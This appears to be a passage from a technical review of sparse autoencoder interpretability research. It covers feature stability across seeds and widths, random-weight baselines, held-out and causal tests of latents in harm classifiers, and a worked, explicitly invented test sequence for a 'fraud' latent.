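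Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used five versions of a large text collection: the full set, the parts based on Wikipedia, the parts not based on it, and two random portions. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in another SAE, and features common in both SAEs' training data were more likely to match.

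The comparison method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and usually about 1%, so the SAEs' overlap is not just a result of similar data. But some of the five versions share text, and the two random portions contain the same kinds of text, so the range of overlap covers both large and small changes in data. The experiment also lacks an untrained model for comparison. Words such as "bank" occur in almost any English collection, so latents for them could recur across datasets even if the model had learned nothing.

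### Random weights

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* tested directly whether readable latents require a trained model. Its authors have since retitled it: Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several altered versions:

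- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.
- A third version was the original model before its first training step.
- As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, so that "bank" never had the same vector twice.

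A language model named 100 latents from each SAE, then used the names to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap in naming scores between trained and randomized versions was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

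Heap and colleagues found that latents from the trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to meanings that many words can express. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, and their spread did not grow in later layers.

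The control suggests why a random model can have readable latents. Readability seems to depend on each word having a consistent vector, and a random network can preserve that consistency. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions, with strength zᵢ for direction dᵢ. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = W Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ = Σᵢ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

The multiplication changes the directions but not their strengths. If only a few strengths were above zero before it, only a few are afterwards, so an SAE may be able to recover them. For example, a random network might give "scam" nearly the same vector each time. A latent for that vector would activate on "scam", and a language model might name it "references to fraud", although the network has learned nothing about fraud.

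Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found some signs that these steps preserve sparse structure or even add to it, but they did not determine which effect explains their main results.

Language may be especially prone to this effect, because many words and topics are rare and their rarity correlates with their meaning. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

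These results refute the general claim that latents are readable only if the model has learned concepts. A narrower version may still hold for latents that respond to a meaning across many different words, or to the same token only in certain contexts. In the refusal experiment by Kissane and colleagues, for instance, latents activated on formatting markers after a harmful request but not after a harmless one. Token identity can't explain that difference, though it could explain a latent that activates on the word "bomb".

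Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of similarity cut-offs, although many latents still got high scores for their names. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the naming scores didn't do. The low recurrence is somewhat surprising, since latents tied to single words might be expected to recur. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, more than three times the number of latents, so different seeds may group the tokens differently.

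### Random parts in the SAE

Another way to test the evidence is to keep the trained model and randomize part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some weights restricted. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and fixed the encoder weights instead in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

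On tests of naming, classification and editing facts, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73 compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. However, a soft-frozen direction can still learn a good deal. If r is its random starting direction and c is a concept's direction at right angles to r, the latent can move to

0.8r + 0.6c

This direction has a similarity of 0.8 to r and 0.6 to the concept, so soft-frozen latents are far from purely random.

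The calculation also suggests one way different seeds could produce different latents for the same concept. An SAE that starts at another random direction s could end at 0.8s + 0.6c. If r and s are at right angles, the two latents have a similarity of only 0.36, so they would count as unrelated under the usual cut-off of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss levels off early, while many directions are still near their starting values. The latents that recur in nearly all the GPT-2 runs have probably moved further from theirs.

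A cleaner test is to fix the SAE's decoder at fully random directions. Such an SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained one, and was clearly worse at editing facts. But at one sparsity setting, its best single latent for a concept classified examples with 70% accuracy, the same as in the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will have some that track it by chance. A researcher who searches a wide SAE for the latent that best separates fraud from harmless requests should therefore run the same search on an SAE with random directions.

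Even a random direction can pick up information from a trained model's activations, so these baselines don't show that the model lacks the concepts. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

SAEs can also miss concepts that are known to be in the data. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with realistic differences in frequency. All four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Features may therefore fail to recur because training failed, even when the data has a single correct list of concepts.

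### A wider SAE

If SAEs uncover a fixed list of concepts, a wider SAE should extend the list of a narrower one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) require such a list to be unique (no other list would do as well), complete (nothing is left out) and atomic (no item breaks down into simpler ones).

Researchers tested whether narrower SAEs were complete by adding latents from wider ones, mainly on GPT-2. If a latent had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the narrower SAE, adding it usually improved reconstruction, which showed that the narrower SAE had been missing information. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Replacing its counterparts in the narrower SAE with it avoided this problem. The wider SAEs therefore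 contained both new information and different divisions of information the narrower ones already had.

To test whether an SAE's latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It often broke a latent into interpretable parts. For example, a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents in narrower SAEs. Leask and colleagues conclude that training wider SAEs is unlikely, on its own, to produce a canonical list of features, and they recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

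Peng and colleagues found more agreement between widths in their embedding models. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five wider SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. This strongly supports a shared core of directions, but those roughly 2,900 directions correspond to only about 2% of the latents in the widest SAE.

The researchers also found that some lost features returned. As SAE width increased, latents for words beginning with "a" first covered fewer of these words, as feature splitting and absorption would predict, and then covered more again. The drop disappeared when the researchers let the narrower SAEs activate as many latents as the widest one, so splitting in these models may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

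The two teams disagree about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues treat latents in wide SAEs as combinations of those in narrow ones, while Peng and colleagues treat some latents in narrow SAEs as combinations of those in wide ones. Peng and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The widest SAE has separate latents for these. But if three directions lie in one plane, any of them can usually be written as a combination of the other two, so geometry alone isn't enough to determine which are basic. The examples that activate a latent can help, as can evidence about which directions the model uses.

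### Three readings of the evidence

The most ambitious interpretation treats features as the model's own units, and Peng and colleagues give it a mathematical basis. If every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, and the inputs combine these directions in enough different ways, then any shorter list that describes the activations equally well must sometimes use at least 2K directions at once. An SAE with too few latents should still find the most common true directions, provided that no concept appears only alongside another.

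On this reading, SAEs vary because of limited width, different concept frequencies and imperfect training. The latents that recur across seeds, widths and datasets support this reading, and so does the collapse of stability in the random GPT-2. But the theorem assumes that a true list of concepts exists. The guarantee for small SAEs also depends on the combined frequency of the concepts that don't fit. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, that total is large and the guarantee covers few concepts, although SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

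Paulo and Belrose favour a more modest reading, in which an SAE gives one useful decomposition among several. The model can still have real structure on this reading, because a region of the activation space can recur with every seed even when the latents that divide it do not, just as two good maps can divide the same land into different districts. The seed and width experiments are the most direct evidence for this reading. It explains less well why half of GPT-2's TopK latents recur in at least 95% of runs, since we would expect less agreement between runs if several divisions were equally good.

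The most sceptical reading is that features largely describe the data. Text already consists of rare, recognizable parts, a network passes them along, and the SAE assigns latents to the more common ones. This would explain why changing the text alters the latents more than changing the seed does, and why random models have readable latents. The explanation works best for latents that respond to particular words. It doesn't explain why latents in trained models respond to a wider range of words in later layers, or why recurrence distinguishes trained models from random ones.

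Each reading could be right about different latents, so it makes more sense to test the latents in question than to choose one reading for SAEs in general. The table shows roughly what each reading predicts if a researcher has found ten fraud latents.

| Change | The model's own units | One decomposition among several | A description of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | The same ten | Fraud divided differently | Much the same ten, as the text is the same |
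| Different text with as much fraud | The same ten, if each kind of fraud is still common | Fraud divided differently | Latents that follow the wording of the new text |
| Random model weights | None of the ten | None of the ten | Most of the ten, as latents for words |
| Wider SAE | The same ten, plus rarer kinds | Fraud divided differently | More latents for common wording |

When only the seed changes, the first and last columns look much the same, so recurrence across seeds doesn't show whether a feature is a unit of the model or a regularity in the text. Randomizing the model's weights distinguishes the two most clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-2 but didn't break down the results by harm category.

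## Whether features predict and cause behaviour on new data

Even if ten fraud latents recur with every seed and disappear when the model's weights are random, they could still have the wrong names or no influence on the model's answers. Researchers need to test the names on examples that weren't used to choose them, and test influence by changing the model's activations and checking whether its answers change.

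### Freezing a feature before scoring it

In a held-out test, researchers choose a latent on one dataset and score that same latent on another. They also have to keep the same threshold for counting the latent as active and the same rule for combining its values across tokens into one score. Adjusting either on the new data would make the result look better than it is.

The new data should differ in wording and source, because examples from the same source share stock phrases. It should also differ in how common each category is. Suppose a latent activates on 95% of phishing requests and 20% of other fraud requests. If 80% of the fraud requests in a collection are phishing, the latent activates on 80% of all fraud requests and looks like a fraud latent. If only 20% are phishing, it activates on 35%.

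The proportion of harmless text matters too. The fraud latent in the earlier example activated on 80% of fraud requests and 2% of harmless ones. If half of all requests concern fraud, 98% of the requests that activate it are about fraud. If only one request in a thousand concerns fraud, that share falls to 4%. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC doesn't depend on the balance between positives and negatives, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

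In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied 1,000 prompts in six ways, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the request in a different format or changing the punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they examined, changes to the context or format shifted latents more than small edits did. They then chose the latents that shifted most consistently on some variants and tested the same latents on new variants. On the new variants, 95% of these latents' responses went in the expected direction, compared with 76% for random latents from the same pool of candidates.

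Mei and Ma also built two linear classifiers that use latents to recognize harmful prompts. When the context or wording changed, the latents they had picked moved the classifiers' scores at least ten times as much as other latents with similar weights. A latent's weight in a classifier therefore does not reliably predict whether the latent will cause mistakes on new prompts.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

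Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ran a held-out test for a more abstract concept, whether a model can answer the question it is given. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents, on two layers of a Gemma 2 chat model. They selected latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, each a passage with a question. In half of the examples, the passage doesn't answer the question. For each latent, they fitted a simple classifier to its value on the last token. They then applied the best ones to other datasets, alongside a linear probe trained on the same examples.

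On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%. In the later of the two layers, the results on other data varied widely:

- On equations, where an unanswerable problem contains a variable with no given value, several latents and the probe did well.
- On IDK, another set of passages and questions, a few latents matched the probe.
- On questions about the ages of real actors and invented people, a few latents did well and the probe did badly.
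- On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the latents did badly.

In the earlier layer, only one of the top latents beat chance on the questions about actors. The latents looked like answerability features on equations but not on BoolQ, so a researcher who tested them on only one of these datasets would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

A separate search on each dataset found a latent with over 80% accuracy. Chance can't explain this, because even on the smallest dataset, with 484 questions, the best of 131,000 unrelated latents would reach only about 60%. But the latents that worked on BoolQ, the equations and the actors were not the ones selected using SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good features exist and the usual selection method misses them. Another possibility is that "answerable" covers several concepts, since noticing an undefined variable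 may have little in common with not recognizing a name.

Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. Selecting latents on BoolQ instead sometimes made the results much worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a passage with a question from a similar example, so they cover only one way for a question to be unanswerable. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways made little difference, so a latent can work with new wording and still fail on a new dataset.

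### Two studies of harm classifiers

Two studies of harm classifiers reached different conclusions about whether SAE latents are useful on new data. In the more favourable one, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons, using either SAE latents or the model's raw activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did the same for harmful intent in general.

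| | Bricken and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | An 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B, chat version |
| Dictionary data | A mix with extra biology text | General text, then chat |
| Classifier training data | Synthetic prompts | 4,046 prompts, mostly from public datasets |
| Latents used | Any number, with a penalty on their weights | 1 to 50 |
| Changed test data | The same kind of prompts, translated or encoded | Prompts from other sources, with new disguises |
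| AUROC of raw activations on changed data | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Result for latents on changed data | Better (0.96) | Worse |

In Anthropic's study, latents outperformed raw activations most clearly on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in other ways. The rise from 0.90 to 0.96 means the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 10% to 4%. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline, which may be preferable when accuracy is the main concern.

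The SAE used for the 0.96 result was trained on a mix that was 90% biology text. Adding biology text improved the classifiers on every test set except the human-written one. The added text was itself synthetic, so some of the new latents may respond to its style.

Google DeepMind's test was harder in that some of its prompts disguised a harmful request, while others asked for something harmless to be done with a harmful text, such as repeating it in capital letters. A latent that responds to dangerous topics would misclassify many of these prompts. Linear probes classified them almost perfectly. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the changed data.

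Smith and colleagues had trained their original SAEs on general text in the chat format, and suspected that this data contained too little chat. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real conversations closed about half the performance gap to the linear probe, and training SAEs from scratch on chat did about as well. Adding the classifier's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

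The SAEs also lost information. When the test data resembled the training data, a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. On the changed data, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning, so a test on familiar data would have missed nearly all of the loss. Anthropic's results also suggest that SAEs lose information, since a classifier trained only on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on latents.

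Several differences in design probably contributed to the opposite conclusions. Anthropic's classifiers did best on synthetic data when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which suits clues scattered through a text. In Gemma, information about harmful intent seemed to collect near the end of the user's message, so using the highest value helped little. The biology classifier could also use any number of latents. Translation changes a prompt's form but keeps its topic, which favours latents that respond to topics. Finally, a baseline of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement.

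Both teams found latents useful for spotting artefacts in labelled data. In Anthropic's synthetic prompts, instructions about academic formatting predicted harmlessness, and both kinds of classifier had learned this correlation. At Google DeepMind, a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the formatting before running the final comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the published scores don't reflect the SAE's role in finding the problem.

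### Changing a latent's value

To test whether a latent affects the model's answers, researchers change the activation x while the model is running. They can suppress latent i by subtracting its contribution, or amplify it by adding s units of its direction:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ  or  x′ = x + s dᵢ

Any large change to the activations can disturb the output, so the intervention needs to be repeated with dᵢ replaced by a random direction r, also of length 1. The repeat changes the activation by the same amount, and the difference between the two results is the effect specific to the latent.

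*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why it matters to compare steering with a random direction, although its steering direction came from a linear probe and not an SAE. The paper reports how often the outputs of OLMo, an open model, fell into a category labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction alone lowered this rate by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, steering along the probe's direction raised the rate by 23.7 points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 17.8. Compared with the unaltered model, the effects are about +17 and −24 points, which would make the direction seem better at suppressing the category than at promoting it. One random direction is a limited control, because another might have a different effect. With a hundred, researchers can check whether the latent's effect falls outside the range of the random directions' effects.

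A latent with no visible effect may need more amplification. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that latents need different amounts of amplification to produce a given effect, and that the amount is partly predictable from how close other latents' directions are. The dictionary's training data could therefore influence the outcome of a causal test, because when a concept common in that data is split into several latents, their directions are close together.

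The effect of suppressing a feature can also depend on the prompt. Anthropic examined two features in a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE) that both seemed to represent green. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned colour codes, and suppressing it when the prompt asked for the code for green changed the answer to the code for blue.

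The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify that feature from the text that activated each one most strongly. It scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering gives 0.5. The score improved to 0.381 with added information about which later features each one influenced, and to 0.355 with the output tokens each one promotes as well. The groups were deliberately difficult, but they show that a name based on top examples may reveal little about a feature's effects.

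Even a clear causal effect doesn't show that a latent is named correctly. The SAE's encoder determines when a latent activates, while the latent's decoder direction determines what amplifying it does. A latent named "fraud" after the prompts that activate it could have a direction that makes the model refuse requests of any kind. Suppressing it would make the model comply with more fraud requests, as expected from its name, but also with more requests about hacking. Researchers therefore also have to measure the effect on other kinds of requests.

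Tests that change several latents at once are less conclusive. In the fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a trained selector chooses which latent values to copy from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. One SAE design scored 0.72–0.74 when fully trained and 0.57–0.62 with its directions fixed at random values. Much of the score therefore didn't require learned directions, because the selector could combine random ones.

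### Trying to refute a name

Researchers can also test a latent's name on text that should not activate it if the name is right. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for latents that supposedly represent reasoning, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They kept the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning text (worked solutions and explanations) and ordinary web text. For each latent, they found the words or short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text, then inserted a few into the web text.

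Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the selected latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations. This threshold is low, and the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and counted only the strongest effect. In the 14 combinations they describe in most detail, the activity of 23% to 66% of latents rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

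For latents that didn't respond to the insertions, the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each one detected and wrote possible counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. These were texts without reasoning that might activate the latent and paraphrases of reasoning text that might not. All 248 latents tested this way failed as reasoning detectors. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

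The sparsity penalty may favour such cues. Suppose every reasoning text contains the same word, which one direction represents at strength 1. Each text also has reasoning content with a typical length of 1, but this content varies across 1,000 directions. With λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the value for the word from 1 to 0.95. The content has a strength of only about 0.03 in each direction, usually too little to justify the penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies the SAE recovers at most about 14% of the content's squared length, even with a perfect set of directions. With 10,000 directions, it recovers less than a millionth. The allocation rule has the same problem with faint concepts, but here the concept is faint because its examples vary.

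The finding that none of the 248 latents passed is less decisive than it looks, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and needed only a few to reject a latent. Running the same procedure on a latent whose label is well supported, such as the Arabic script latent, would show whether any latent can pass. The study also tested only single latents, so a group of them could still represent reasoning.

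Researchers need to choose trigger words with particular care for a concept like fraud. If they insert "phishing" into a recipe, the text now mentions fraud, so a genuine fraud latent should respond. They should instead insert words that accompany fraud requests without meaning fraud, such as "step-by-step guide".

Amplifying a latent wouldn't expose this kind of mistake. A latent for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and so appear more reflective. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three of their candidate latents, accuracy on two difficult benchmarks stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. They compared the results only with the unaltered model, so a random change of the same size might have done as much damage.

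### Data with known concepts

Nobody has a correct list of a real model's concepts to check an SAE against, but synthetic activations can be built from a known list. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines 16,384 known concept directions in 768 dimensions. Some concepts are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many occur only when a more general concept is present. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because real SAEs presumably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

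No SAE design recovered the concepts cleanly. With each latent used as a detector for its closest true concept, the best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. Another design, which selects its active latents one at a time, gave the best reconstructions but recovered concepts poorly. A researcher working with a real model, where the true concepts are unknown, would have seen only the good reconstructions.

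In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the two kinds of test that Ghosh and colleagues had used to compare random with diversity-based sampling. Both tests switch off selected latents. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. On synthetic data, where the concepts are known, SAEs that had recovered the concepts better could score worse on the test of whether switching off latents breaks a spurious association. The evidence from these tests in favour of random sampling is therefore weaker than it seemed.

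Researchers can't use synthetic data to check whether feature names are accurate, because its concepts are only numbered directions. Using it also means assuming that every concept is a single direction, and nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since an SAE could meet it and still fail on a language model. The benchmark also lacks very rare concepts. Its rarest occur in about 1 in 2,000 examples, whereas the widest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE could capture concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens.

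### A test sequence for a "fraud" latent

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 harmful prompts, 400 of them about fraud, and reads the ten prompts that most strongly activate each of 1,000 latents. She finds a latent with eight fraud prompts among its ten and labels it "fraud". The table shows one order in which she could test that label, with invented results.

| Test | Invented result | Artefact excluded |
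|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and recount | 60 latents have at least eight fraud prompts, compared with 12 after shuffling | The number of such latents comes only from the high share of fraud prompts |
| Add "step-by-step guide" to harmless requests and remove it from fraud requests | The latent activates on 3% of the harmless requests and 78% of the fraud requests | It responds to a stock phrase |
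| Freeze the latent and score it on prompts from other sources, with ten kinds of fraud in equal numbers | It activates on 74% of fraud requests, 5% of other harmful requests and 4% of banking questions | It responds to one source's style, one common kind of fraud, harm in general or banking |
| Repeat the search with random SAE directions and with random model weights | The best latents found do much worse on the new prompts | A wide SAE contains a match by luck, or word identity alone is enough |
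| Suppress the latent, and separately remove 100 random directions of equal size | Refusals of fraud requests fall from 90% to 62%, compared with 86% or more for the random directions | The latent has no influence, or any change of that size would have the same effect |

Shuffling comes first because it needs no new prompts or further runs of the model, and it also shows how much to trust the original list. About 12 of the 60 candidates could be on the list by chance, so the result supports the group more than any one latent. If shuffling had also produced about 60 candidates, there would have been no reason to single out this latent.

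The phrase test comes next because it takes little work and a failure would show that the latent tracks the phrase rather than fraud. A latent that tracks "step-by-step guide" would activate on nearly all the altered harmless requests and almost none of the altered fraud requests. Testing the latent on new data first could mislead, since the new prompts might contain the same phrase.

Testing a latent on held-out prompts can also show that its label is wrong. Suppose a latent labelled "requests for help committing fraud" activates on 65% of new prompts that ask how to avoid being defrauded. The latent then represents fraud as a topic, and a filter based on it would block many people seeking protection.

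The causal test also needs a comparison with other harms, such as hacking. If suppressing the latent makes the model comply with more hacking requests as well as more fraud requests, its direction affects refusal in general. If only refusals of fraud requests fall, and refusals of hacking requests stay at about 92%, the effect is more specific to fraud. If neither refusal rate changes, the latent may still detect fraud accurately without affecting refusal, or other latents may compensate when it is suppressed.

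The researcher can stop here if her claim is about this one latent. To claim that the model distinguishes more kinds of fraud than of self-harm, she would have to train a second SAE on text with equal amounts and variety of each, because none of the tests in the table changes the SAE's training data.
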